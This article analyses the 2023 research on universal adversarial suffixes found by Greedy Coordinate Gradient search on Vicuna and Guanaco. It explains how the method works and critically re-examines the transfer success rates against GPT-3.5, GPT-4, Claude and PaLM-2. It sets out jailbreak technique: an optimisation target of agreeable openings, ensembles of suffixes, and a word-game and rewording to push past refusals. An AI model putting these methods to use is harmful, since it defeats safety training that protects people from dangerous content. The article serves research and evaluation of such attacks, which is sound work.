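# The transfer of the 2023 universal adversarial suffixes to ChatGPT, Bard, Claude and PaLM-2

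## Background: refusal training, adversarial suffixes and the 2023 chatbots

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which describes a method for finding short strings of text, mostly gibberish to a human reader, that make chatbots answer requests they normally refuse. They computed the strings on small open models, which anyone can download and inspect, and then tried the same strings on commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose inner workings they could not see. The strings worked often on some of the commercial models and rarely on others.

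A jailbreak is an input that makes a chatbot comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. An adversarial suffix is a type of jailbreak in which an attacker adds a string, found by automated search, to the end of a request. The suffix is universal if it works on many different requests, and it transfers if it works on a model other than the source model, which is the one the search ran on. The search needs the source model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model behaves. A target model is one on which the attacker only tries the finished suffix.

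### How the chatbots learned to refuse

A language model takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word. The model writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. This pretraining gives the model most of its knowledge, including knowledge that developers don't want a chatbot to share.

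Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their team at OpenAI trained GPT-3 toward the second goal in three steps. First, hired labelers wrote good answers to a sample of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next, labelers ranked alternative replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which reply a labeler would prefer. Finally, the language model produced replies, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. The last two steps are preference training, better known as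 reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT, which it fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller, more specific dataset) from a model in its GPT-3.5 series.

Developers train a model to refuse by choosing which replies to reward. OpenAI described how it did this for GPT-4 in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Preference training alone could leave a model brittle on unsafe requests, so the company added training prompts that ask for harmful things and a set of automatic graders. Each grader was GPT-4 with a written rubric, which it used to classify a reply as, for example, a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a harmless answer. OpenAI rewarded refusals on the harmful prompts and answers on prompts it knew to be safe. By its own measurement, this and related work made GPT-4 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond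 to requests for disallowed content. OpenAI conceded that jailbreaks still existed and recommended monitoring for abuse as a complement to training. Anthropic's Claude had similar safety training, which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, summarize as fine-tuning on human preferences and on feedback from AI models.

Refusal training changes the probabilities of the model's responses but doesn't remove the knowledge it acquired in pretraining. After a harmful request, the trained model gives most of the probability to openings that decline and a small but nonzero share to openings that comply. Every token in the prompt influences that share, so an attacker who can choose some of the tokens can try to raise it again.

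### Jailbreaks by hand

Users began to do this by hand soon after ChatGPT appeared. They wrote elaborate role plays and other framings in ordinary language, tried them in the chat window and shared the ones that worked on social media. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a survey named after the best-known role play, covers 1,405 jailbreak prompts from 14 sources, which 803 user accounts had created or passed on. Of these accounts, 28 each worked on their prompts for more than 100 days, with an average of nine prompts per account.

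Writing jailbreaks by hand required no access to the model's weights and no computing power, and a failed attempt took about a minute. It also worked well. In mid-2023, Wei and his co-authors built their own attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, and these attacks succeeded on all 32 requests in a set adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). Commercial chatbots were therefore already known to be vulnerable by July 2023. But each manual jailbreak took ingenuity, and providers could often patch it easily once they knew of it, as Zou and colleagues noted on the web page that accompanies their paper.

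Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why such prompts work. The first is competing objectives: developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make the first two aims conflict with the third. The second is mismatched generalization: pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model can competently process some inputs that it was never trained to refuse. Both remain hypotheses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the pair as the prominent explanation but describes the specific reasons for the failures as insufficiently understood.

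### Why automated search seemed not to work

By 2023, researchers had known for a decade that neural networks are open to automated attack. In image classification, an attacker can compute a change to the pixels that is too small for a person to see but makes a network assign almost any label the attacker chooses. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Computing one is comparatively easy because pixel values vary continuously, so the attacker can adjust each value slightly in the direction that helps. Text is harder to attack because tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted slightly, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length.

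A month before the suffix paper, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested two existing search methods, ARCA and GBDA, in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*. Each method chose thirty tokens of a chat message to try to make the model emit specific toxic words. The highest success rate was 84% on GPT-2, an old model without any safety training, 61% on a chat version of Meta's LLaMA without explicit safety training, and 8% on Vicuna, an open chatbot with some safety training.

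The low success rate on Vicuna could mean that safety training had made the model robust, or that the searches were poor. Carlini and colleagues tested the searches on GPT-2 puzzles that they had already solved by brute force, so any failure had to come from the search. ARCA solved 11% of the puzzles, and 31% when given ten times as many tokens. The Vicuna result was therefore weak evidence of safety, and they conjectured that a better search would make aligned text models produce harmful output. They also based this on their attacks on open models that accept both images and text, where attacks through the image succeeded every time.

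The July paper supported the conjecture about a month later. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, the first two names on the June paper, are also among the July paper's six authors.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

The search method in the July paper goes by the name Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It starts from an arbitrary suffix and improves it one token at a time, guided by a single number, the loss:

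L = −log p(target opening | request + suffix)

Here p is the probability that the model, given the request followed by the suffix, begins its reply with an opening the attacker has chosen in advance. It is the product of the probabilities of the opening's tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of p, so it falls as p rises, from about 0.69 when p is 50% to about 0.01 when p is 99%. The attacker may change only the suffix.

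The target is an affirmative opening, in which the chatbot agrees to help and restates the request. A complete harmful reply would be a bad target because it would single out one of the many wordings that serve the attacker's purpose and tie the suffix to one request. The opening is also enough in practice. Carlini and colleagues had observed that a model that begins with harmful output goes on producing it without further pressure. Wei and his co-authors suggested that this happens because refusals rarely follow enthusiastic agreement in pretraining text, so a model that has begun by agreeing is unlikely to switch to refusing. In their test on GPT-4, a jailbreak that demanded an agreeable opening elicited harmful answers, while the same prompt with a bare greeting in place of that opening did not.

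Restating the request in the target helps ensure that the model agrees to that request and not another one. If the target were a single word of assent, the search could reach it with a suffix that cancels the original question and asks for something harmless.

Choosing the swaps is difficult because a vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens, any of which could go into any position of the suffix, and running the model on every combination would take far too long. GCG narrows the choice with gradients, which give the rate at which the loss would change if an input changed by a tiny amount. Tokens cannot change by tiny amounts, but the network represents each token as a row of numbers, and the attacker can calculate the gradient as if those numbers could vary freely. A single calculation then gives a rough estimate of how much each possible replacement at each position would lower the loss.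 The estimate is unreliable because a real swap changes those numbers by much more than a tiny amount, so GCG uses it only to make a shortlist. It then runs the model on a random selection from the shortlist, measures the true loss for each swap, keeps the best one and repeats the process.

Zou and colleagues acknowledge that little of their method, GCG, was new. AutoPrompt, a 2020 method, works in nearly the same way, but it picks one token position before comparing replacements, while GCG compares candidates from all positions at once.

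A suffix that fits a single request on a single model may owe its success to some accident of that wording or that network. The team therefore added up the losses over 25 different harmful requests, each with its own affirmative opening, and minimized the sum. A swap that helps with one request and hurts with the others now scores badly, so the search favours tokens that exploit something the requests have in common. That is the route to universality. The same reasoning applies to models. By also summing over several source models, the researchers penalized whatever depended on the peculiarities of one network, in the hope that the remainder would work on networks outside the set:

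total loss = Σ over source models Σ over requests of L

When the team optimized a suffix directly on Vicuna-7B, the attack succeeded on 98% of requests that the search had not used. With a suffix optimized on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, it succeeded on 84% of such requests on that model. Both models have seven billion weights ("7B"), which was small even by the standards of 2023.

The paper's own comparison does not support crediting the new search rule with the difference between the earlier 8% and the 98%. AutoPrompt, given the same target openings and the same 25 requests, also reached 98% on Vicuna-7B. It fell behind only on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 35% against 84%. GBDA, one of the two methods that had failed in June, failed again, with 6% and 0%. The tasks also differed, since the June study demanded particular toxic words and the July study counted any reply that made a reasonable attempt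 at the request. Against Vicuna, a three-year-old algorithm was good enough once it was given a suitable goal. Zou and colleagues wondered why nobody had tried this before. They suspected that earlier work on text had concentrated on fooling classifiers, where the attacker must preserve the meaning of a passage and a string of junk demonstrates nothing.

### Vicuna and Guanaco

The source models for the transfer experiments came from two families. Both descend from Meta's language model LLaMA, but their makers added different things to it.

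The Vicuna Team (2023), a group of students and academics from several universities, released its chatbot on 30 March 2023. It had fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on ShareGPT. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost around $300. Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, is relevant to why the suffixes did so well against OpenAI's models in particular. The team described no preference training. Vicuna learned to talk by imitating ChatGPT's side of the conversations, and presumably picked up its refusals the same way. The team warned that it had not optimized Vicuna enough to guarantee safety, and it screened inputs to the public demonstration with a filter from OpenAI. Security researchers nonetheless used Vicuna as a standard example of an aligned model, which makes the 98% success rate against it sound more surprising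 than it is.

Guanaco comes from *QLoRA* (2023), a paper about fine-tuning large models on modest hardware. It was trained on OASST1, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated for the Open Assistant project. The collection includes ratings of alternative replies, but Guanaco's developers used them only to select the best-rated reply at each turn for the model to imitate. They did no reinforcement learning. The OASST1 guidelines forbade contributors to use GPT models, so Guanaco, unlike Vicuna, was not meant to imitate ChatGPT's style.

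It is slightly uncertain which source models Zou and colleagues used. Their introduction lists Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B and Guanaco-7B, but their description of the transfer experiment adds Guanaco-13B. According to that description, they optimized two suffixes on only the two Vicuna models and a third on all four models. On either list, every source model derives from LLaMA, and none had gone through the kind of preference training that OpenAI gave GPT-4.

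### Transfer, and what stood behind the chat windows

GCG uses a model's gradients, which cannot be computed without its weights. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept their chatbots' weights secret, so outsiders could not run the search on those models. Users could only send text and read the replies, which is called black-box access. If the suffixes had worked only on the models they were optimized on, the method would have threatened only open models, and anyone with an open model's weights can remove its refusals more simply, such as by training it further.

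Transfer removes this protection. The attacker does all the searching privately on a downloaded model, for as long as necessary, and then pastes the result into the commercial product. The provider sees one or a few odd messages instead of the thousands of queries that a search on its own system would require. Researchers had long known that adversarial images could transfer between image classifiers, and Zou and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about half of a set of short toxic prompts optimized on GPT-2 also worked on a much larger OpenAI model. Transfer had proved far less reliable for audio. No one had shown that automatically generated, universal jailbreaks transferred reliably to a wide range of chat models, and Zou and colleagues called their result surprising.

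News reports on the paper referred to ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, which are products. Each product consists of a model plus whatever the company adds to it, such as hidden instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, and unannounced updates. The percentages in the paper are for models, and for OpenAI's models they are for specific dated versions.

| Company | Public product | Models with measured rates | How far the two coincide |
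|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301), GPT-4 (gpt-4-0314) | OpenAI described gpt-3.5-turbo as the model in ChatGPT |
| Google | Bard | PaLM-2 | Rates for PaLM-2 only; Bard appears in screenshots |
| Anthropic | Claude chat site | claude-instant-1 (the paper's "Claude-1"), Claude 2 | The site seemed to have a content filter that the developer interface lacked |

The link between the public chatbot and the model offered to developers is closest for OpenAI. When the company opened gpt-3.5-turbo to outside developers in March 2023, *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* presented it as the same model used in ChatGPT. Developers reach the model through an API, an interface that lets one program send text to another. They could use the current recommended version or, as Search Engine Journal reported, pin a specific one such as gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. But the sample conversations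 on the suffix paper's web page came from the API, and Zou and colleagues cautioned there that the public ChatGPT page might behave slightly differently.

The gap is wider for Google, since a success rate for PaLM-2 can't be assumed to hold for Bard, which has its own instructions and filters. Anthropic's results are the hardest of the three to interpret. On the chat site, many requests returned no generated text, which led Zou and colleagues to infer that a filter examined the prompt before Claude received it. They saw no such filter in the API. A refusal on the site could therefore reflect the filter, the model's training or both. The label "Claude-1" can also mislead, because it refers to claude-instant-1, a different model from the Claude v1.3 that Wei and colleagues attacked in the same month.

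## What the 2023 experiment did and the rates it reported

Zou and colleagues measured transfer by sending several hundred harmful requests to each commercial model, with and without a suffix, and counting how often the model complied. The rate depends on how many suffixes the attacker may try on each request and how many replies each suffix gets, and these numbers varied across the rates they reported. The full results are in the December 2023 revision of the paper.

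### The test requests

Existing benchmarks for attacks on language models dealt with specific tasks, such as fooling a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The team therefore built its own set of requests, AdvBench, and had a language model write most of it. The researchers wrote 50 harmful instructions, showed five at a time to Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, a Vicuna model without the usual refusals, and asked it for ten more. This produced 500 instructions on themes such as cybercrime, misinformation, discrimination and dangerous or illegal advice. AdvBench also includes 500 harmful sentences for a model to repeat word for word, but the team reported those results only for open models.

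The search used 25 of the instructions, and the team tested the finished suffixes on 388 others. A suffix that only fitted the wording of the original 25 would have scored badly. In describing the test, the researchers don't explain why they used only 388 of the 475 remaining instructions. Every percentage in their results table corresponds to a whole number of instructions out of 388, so readers can safely convert the rates back into counts.

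With a sample of 388 requests, the margin of error for a rate near 50% would normally be about five percentage points either way. The real margin is probably wider because some of the requests are nearly identical. Two of the 15 examples printed in the paper are requests for identity theft instructions in slightly different words, and a suffix that works on one will probably work on the other.

### Three searches, four strings

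The team ran the search three times, twice on the two Vicuna models and once on those plus the Guanaco models. The first two runs differed only in the random seed, which determines the search's random choices. Each run lasted 500 steps, and the team kept the suffix with the lowest loss. The search started with one request and added another only when the current suffix succeeded on all the earlier ones, because the team had found this more effective than starting with all 25. They also made a fourth, longer suffix by joining the three end to end.

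Three searches are a small sample. Testing on 388 requests reduces the error from the choice of requests, but it gives little information about how well another run of the same search would have done, because all 388 requests were tested with the same few strings. The strings sometimes had very different success rates. On claude-instant-1, the better of the two Vicuna suffixes succeeded on 2.6% of requests and the suffix from all four source models on 37.6%. Suffixes that Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) later made with the 2023 setup failed on many of the models they tried.

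### How the team queried the models

The researchers set the temperature to 0 for the GPT and Claude models. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply every time. Each string therefore got one attempt per request.

For PaLM-2, the team kept Google's default settings, which include a temperature of 0.9, because the model was more likely to produce harmful replies with them. Its replies varied from one attempt to the next, so the team looked at eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied.

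The researchers counted a reply as compliant if it made a reasonable attempt at fulfilling the request, which they sometimes had to judge by eye. They also ran two baselines. In one, they sent the request alone. In the other, they added a plain instruction to start the reply with "Sure, here's", the kind of agreeable opening that the suffixes were also optimized to produce.

The table gives the success rates in percent.

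| Added to the request | Source models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | claude-instant-1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "Sure, here's" instruction | none | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two suffixes | Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| One suffix | Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined | Vicuna and Guanaco | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
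| Ensemble: any of the four strings | Vicuna and Guanaco | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The third row slightly overstates how well the Vicuna suffixes worked. The team had two of them and reported only the rate of the better one, which they could not identify until they had the test results. They did not report whether the same suffix was better on all five models.

### What the models did without a suffix

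Without any suffix, GPT-4 complied with 31 of the 388 requests and GPT-3.5 with seven. GPT-4's 31 are not jailbreaks in the usual sense, because it had not refused them. Leaving them out changes the success rate only a little. The ensemble succeeded on 182 of the full 388 requests, or 47%. Of the 357 requests that GPT-4 refused or deflected on its own, the ensemble succeeded on between 42% and 51%, depending on how many of the 31 are among the 182.

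The plain instruction to begin with an agreeable opening raised GPT-4's count from 31 to 51 and GPT-3.5's from seven to 22, but had no effect on PaLM-2 or either Claude model. The best short suffix found by automated search reached 134 on GPT-4 and 184 on GPT-3.5.

The PaLM-2 baselines show whether asking eight times is enough to get a harmful answer. If the team applied the eight-reply rule to the baselines too, as its description suggests, PaLM-2 complied in none of its 3,104 replies to the bare requests and none of another 3,104 replies to requests with the "Sure, here's" instruction. Repetition made the suffixes look stronger on PaLM-2, but it cannot by itself explain their success.

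The team also tried the suffixes on six smaller open models. On one of them, Pythia-12B, the success rate was nearly 100%, but the plain instruction did equally well, so that result doesn't show whether the search helped. On the other open models, the suffixes beat the instruction by a wide margin. Their success rate was close to 100% on several models not used in the search, but markedly lower on ChatGLM-6B.

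Neither baseline is a serious jailbreak of the kind people were writing by hand in 2023. Zou and colleagues expected automated attacks to be much faster and more effective than manual ones, but their experiment on the commercial models did not test this. Wei and colleagues' hand-built attacks had a perfect score on GPT-4, but on a smaller and different set of requests, so that result does not establish which approach was stronger.

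### One suffix or several

The ensemble rate is the share of requests on which at least one of the four strings succeeded. The researchers tried the strings in turn on each request until one worked or none were left. On all five models, the ensemble rate is higher than the rate for any single string, but the difference varies widely between models.

| Model | Best short suffix | Joined string | Ensemble | Gain of the ensemble over the best short suffix |
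|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 184 (47.4%) | 309 (79.6%) | 336 (86.6%) | 152 requests |
| GPT-4 | 134 (34.5%) | 94 (24.2%) | 182 (46.9%) | 48 requests |
| claude-instant-1 | 146 (37.6%) | 149 (38.4%) | 186 (47.9%) | 40 requests |
| Claude 2 | 7 (1.8%) | 5 (1.3%) | 8 (2.1%) | 1 request |
| PaLM-2 | 140 (36.1%) | 56 (14.4%) | 256 (66.0%) | 116 requests |

Both kinds of rate are legitimate. The single-suffix rate measures how universal a suffix is, and no short suffix worked on as many as half of the requests to any of the commercial models. There is reason to prefer the ensemble rate for measuring how exposed a model is to a patient attacker, who can easily try all four strings by pasting in the next one after each refusal.

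The ensemble rates became the headline figures. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, a set of slides about the work by Wang, Zou and colleagues, charts them beside the rates for the bare requests and leaves out the single-suffix results. For GPT-3.5, the chart shows 2% for the bare requests, which were tried once each, and 87% for the ensemble, which allowed up to four attempts per request. A footnote to the chart reads only "Against 5", which may refer to the five models or to five attempts, though the paper describes four strings.

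On GPT-3.5, most of the ensemble's success came from the joined string, which alone worked on 309 requests. The three short suffixes added only 27 more. On GPT-4, the joined string succeeded less often than the better suffixes within it. Zou and colleagues attributed this to its length, which made GPT-4 more likely to misunderstand the message and ask what the user meant. Some of GPT-4's apparent resistance was therefore confusion rather than an effect of safety training. With the joined string, the success rate on PaLM-2 also fell, from 36.1% to 14.4%, but the researchers offered no explanation for that.

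The ensemble's gain also depends on whether the strings succeed on the same requests or on different ones. Suppose that success with one string had no bearing on success with another. On GPT-4, the three strings with published rates would then together succeed on

1 − (1 − 0.345)(1 − 0.291)(1 − 0.242) ≈ 65%

of requests, and the unreported second Vicuna suffix could only add to that. The actual ensemble rate was 46.9%. The strings must therefore have succeeded largely on the same requests, while GPT-4 withstood all four on just over half of the set. Trying more strings of the same kind would probably have brought diminishing returns.

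For PaLM-2, by contrast, the same calculation gives about 63% for the three strings with published rates and at most 75% with the fourth. The actual rate was 66.0%, so the strings' successes combined roughly as they would if they were independent. This may be because each new string also meant eight new random replies, or because different strings suited different requests. The published figures are not enough to separate the two explanations.

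The ensemble worked on eight requests to Claude 2, which is evidence of a small effect but not of a practical attack. Misjudging one reply in 50 would produce about as many apparent successes. But the bare requests produced none under the same judging, and Zou and colleagues emphasized that the suffixes could draw out behaviour that Claude 2 otherwise never showed.

When the researchers added the Guanaco models to the search, the number of requests that succeeded rose from ten to 146 on claude-instant-1 and fell slightly on GPT-4, from 134 to 113. They drew attention to the increase on claude-instant-1, but Guanaco may not have caused it. They made only one suffix using the Guanaco models, and a lucky random seed could have produced the same difference.

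### Up to 32 chances on PaLM-2

PaLM-2's rates are hard to compare with the others because an attempt counted as a success if at least one of eight replies complied, whereas GPT-4 had to comply in a single reply. The ensemble used four strings per request, which gave the attacker up to 32 chances on PaLM-2 and up to four on the GPT and Claude models.

A simple calculation illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose that each PaLM-2 reply had the same chance p of complying, whatever the request, and that the replies were independent of each other. The chance that all eight refuse is then (1 − p)^8. The best suffix on PaLM-2 had a success rate of 36.1%, so

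1 − (1 − p)^8 = 0.361, which gives p ≈ 0.054.

Under these assumptions, a single reply would comply 5.4% of the time. For the ensemble, the same calculation, with 32 chances and an overall rate of 66.0%, gives an average of about 3.3% per reply.

These numbers are illustrations, not estimates of what PaLM-2 did. PaLM-2 surely complied more readily with some requests than with others, and any such difference means that the average chance per reply was higher than 5.4%. At the opposite extreme, if PaLM-2 always complied with 36.1% of the requests and never with the rest, one reply would succeed as often as eight, and the single-reply rate would be 36.1%. The true value lies between 5.4% and 36.1%. Narrowing that range would require knowing how many of the eight replies complied for each request, but Zou and colleagues reported only whether any did.

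PaLM-2's rates are hard to compare with GPT-4's because PaLM-2 got eight attempts at a temperature of 0.9 and GPT-4 did not. Counting the best of eight is a reasonable way to measure danger, since a real attacker can ask again, but GPT-4 might also have complied more often with eight attempts. PaLM-2's higher ensemble rate, 66.0% against 46.9% for GPT-4, is therefore not good evidence that Google's model was weaker. The same difference in attempts affects the single-suffix rates, which were 36.1% for PaLM-2 and 34.5% for GPT-4.

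### Figures that disagree

Zou and colleagues gave several different success rates for the same models in different parts of the paper.

| Where the figure appears | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | "up to 84%" for the two models together | "up to 84%" for the two models together |
| Overview of results | 87.9% | 53.6% |
| Table of results, ensemble | 86.6% | 46.9% |
| Closing summary of the transfer test | no figure | "over 50%" |

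The gap for GPT-3.5 is trivial, at five requests out of 388. For GPT-4 it is 26 requests, enough to change whether the attack worked on more or less than half of them. The 84% figure matches no rate in the table for commercial models. It appears in the paper's tables only as the rate for direct attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the match may be a coincidence.

The overview figures might come from an earlier run of the same test. They correspond to 341 and 208 requests out of 388, but this is weak evidence because about two in five percentages with one decimal place would match a whole number of requests by chance. The overview also attributes its rates to suffixes optimized on the two Vicuna models alone, but the PaLM-2 and Claude 2 rates in the same sentence match those for the ensemble, which included the suffix made with Guanaco.

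The table is the best guide to the rates because Zou and colleagues explained how they obtained each row, and Wang and colleagues' chart gives the same values, rounded: 87% for GPT-3.5, 47% for GPT-4, 66% for PaLM-2, 48% for claude-instant-1 and 2% for Claude 2. The overview's 53.6% would have appeared in the chart as 54%.

Other discrepancies suggest hurried editing. It is unclear which Guanaco models the team used. In a bar chart of results for the open models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the main bars average over the suffixes according to the caption, but show the best suffix for each open model according to the text. These problems don't cast doubt on the basic finding that the suffixes transferred, but they do mean it is safer to quote rates from the table and name the row.

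The 2.1% success rate that Zou and colleagues gave for Claude in their introduction is the ensemble rate for Claude 2. The ensemble rate for claude-instant-1, the other Anthropic model they tested, was 47.9%, slightly higher than for GPT-4.

### What the screenshots add

The paper's opening figure shows ChatGPT, Claude 2, Bard and Llama-2 each answering a request for a plan to destroy humanity. These conversations took place in chat interfaces, whereas Wang and colleagues labelled the models in their chart of success rates as API models. The screenshots are evidence that the attack could, at least once, get past whatever safeguards a company had placed around its model, but they do not show how often it did.

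For Bard, Zou and colleagues published only a screenshot of one conversation, with no count of failed attempts. Wang and colleagues labelled the PaLM-2 bar in their chart "PaLM-2 (Bard)", so readers may take its 66% as Bard's success rate, but the team did not report measuring a rate for Bard. In the published reply, Bard gave the requested list and then added a second list with the opposite content, about promoting peace and protecting the environment. Some of the suffixes contain fragments that read like English instructions, and Bard appears to have followed one of them.

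The evidence does not support either part of the figure caption's claim that the attack produced a "single adversarial prompt" that "consistently circumvents" the alignment of these chatbots. The full conversations in the appendix contain different suffixes for ChatGPT, Bard and Llama-2, and ChatGPT's is several times as long as Bard's. The measured success rate of the best single string was also inconsistent, ranging from 79.6% on GPT-3.5 to 1.8% on Claude 2.

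The Claude 2 screenshot required extra manual work. Before making the request, the researchers set up a simple word game with the chatbot that replaced key terms with other words. They then sent the request with a suffix, and Claude 2 complied. Wang and colleagues described the whole attack as two steps, attacking open models and copying the result into public chatbots, and added that "there is no Step 3". The word game was an additional step, and it resembled the manual jailbreaks that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. The researchers acknowledged this but thought it quite possible to automate the word game too. They did not report how Claude 2 responded to the word game without a suffix, so the screenshot does not show how much the suffix contributed.

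The sample conversations on the project's web page are even weaker evidence. They contain real replies from GPT-3.5, but Zou and colleagues explained on the page that they had fixed the examples in advance. They had selected replies that showed the potential for bad behaviour but were vague enough to do little harm.

Before publication, the team shared its results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and expected some of the published strings to stop working as a result. If a chatbot later refused a prompt containing one of those strings, that would be weak evidence against the original measurements.

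### Thirty seconds of rewording

The ensemble failed on 52 of the 388 requests to GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues suspected that the model still tended to refuse the most extreme ones. To test how firm these refusals were, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording the human-readable part of each failed request. Simple changes, such as asking for a different kind of text, brought the success rate to nearly 100%.

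The researchers gave no exact count for this test. They also did not try the reworded requests without a suffix, so the rewording may have worked by itself or only because the suffix had already weakened the model's tendency to refuse. The person rewording the requests was also an expert on the attack. With those reservations, the result indicates that GPT-3.5's remaining refusals depended heavily on the exact wording of a request, and that an attacker with a little patience could have succeeded more than 86.6% of the time.

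The figure of nearly 100% should not be extended to the other companies' models, because the team did not repeat the exercise on all of them and described its successes elsewhere as anecdotal. It also came from combining automated search with human effort, so it is not comparable to the rates in the table as a measure of how well the suffixes transferred.

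## Three readings of the results

Researchers disagree about what the 2023 success rates mean. Zou and colleagues took them as evidence of a weakness that aligned language models share. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, accept that suffixes can transfer but argue that transfer is inconsistent and depends heavily on how developers trained the target model. Researchers who study jailbreak evaluation make the more basic objection that a success rate means little unless readers know how the responses were judged, how many attempts were made and which requests were tested.

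### A weakness that aligned models share

The argument for a general weakness is that the suffixes transferred to models that had little in common with the source models. The source models all derived from LLaMA, while the commercial targets came from other companies, which probably used different designs and training methods. Some targets also split text into different tokens, so they received a different sequence from the one the search had tuned. The best short suffix still succeeded on more than a third of the requests to GPT-4, to claude-instant-1 and, with eight replies per request, to PaLM-2, although a suffix that exploited only a quirk of Vicuna's weights should have failed on these models.

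Zou and colleagues suggested that some of this vulnerability may be expected in any language models trained on similar text. They pointed to a 2019 theory by Ilyas and colleagues that image classifiers learn patterns that predict the right label but are easily disrupted by small changes to the input. Under this theory, different classifiers trained on similar data learn many of the same fragile patterns, so an input that fools one can fool another. The suffix experiment did not test whether the theory holds for chatbots.

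The search itself provides some evidence of a shared weakness. During the run on the source models, Vicuna and Guanaco, the team tried intermediate suffixes on models outside the search. Transfer improved in the first half of the run, while the loss was falling steeply, and then began to decline as the loss levelled off. Early changes that worked on the source models also tended to work on the others. The researchers suspected that later changes overfitted the suffix to the source models, making it less effective on others.

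Ordinary instruction-following is a less worrying explanation for some of the transfer, but it can't explain much of it. One suffix contained a fragment of near-English that roughly amounted to an instruction to open agreeably, which any model that reads English might follow. However, plainly instructing the commercial models to open that way had little or no effect, and other suffixes had less recognizable structure.

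*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, a 2024 workshop paper, makes a stronger claim than the 2023 team did. It describes GCG suffixes as "inherently universal and transferable" even when they were optimized on one model and one request. If that holds for typical suffixes and not only the best ones, it is strong evidence for a general weakness.

Automation makes such a weakness more serious, because after a company blocks a known string, an attacker can run the search again with a different random seed. On their project page, Zou and colleagues wrote that the method allows a "virtually unlimited number of such attacks". This is an extrapolation from how the method works, since the transfer experiment used only three searches.

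### A real effect with local limits

Meade, Patel and Reddy, of McGill University and the Mila research institute, say that their results do not contradict the 2023 measurements. They reproduced some of those measurements, including the transfer to GPT-3.5. They object to the belief, which the 2023 paper encouraged, that a suffix optimized on one model will generally jailbreak others.

Meade and colleagues object that GCG is unreliable, meaning that most runs of the search fail to produce a good suffix, and that transfer is inconsistent, meaning that a suffix made on one set of source models fails on most other models. Both claims concern what usually happens, so a few excellent suffixes would not refute them. Meade and colleagues also stress that they do not rule out suffixes that transfer to well-aligned models.

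Meade and colleagues attribute the pattern largely to how the target learned to refuse. Among their 13 open models, those with preference training almost always resisted suffixes made on other models, while many that had only been trained to imitate example conversations did not. Vicuna and Guanaco, the source models for the 2023 suffixes, were trained by imitation. The team concludes that a model can easily learn to refuse ordinary harmful requests without becoming robust to attack. If they are right, the 2023 suffixes mainly exposed the limits of safety training by imitation.

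Other researchers have also had trouble with GCG. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a study of the internal features behind refusal, reports that GCG was ineffective on both the Gemma and the Llama model it examined, and it used suffixes from another source instead. This is evidence about how reliable the search is, but it provides little evidence about transfer.

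This account doesn't easily explain the results on commercial models. OpenAI gave GPT-3.5 preference training, yet the 2023 ensemble still succeeded on 86.6% of requests, so preference training can't be enough to stop transferred suffixes. Meade and colleagues report results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but leave them out of the main argument, because OpenAI may have patched the models and outsiders don't know what filters or hidden instructions it uses. This caution is reasonable, but it leaves their explanation largely untested on the products that drew attention to the 2023 paper.

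### A problem of measurement

In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft treat a success rate as an estimate of the probability that a given kind of attack, with a given number of attempts, succeeds on a request drawn from a given population. They argue that two rates are comparable only if the probabilities they estimate are comparable and both estimates are accurate.

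The number of attempts per request can completely change what a success rate measures. In one published comparison, a rival method got 392 replies per request and GCG got one. Even if each reply independently had a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 replies would include at least one harmful reply 98% of the time. The reported success rates on Llama-2-13B-Chat were 89% for the rival and 31% for GCG, and Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such figures can't show which method is better. The mismatch made GCG look weak here, so their criticism does not imply that the 2023 rates were too high.

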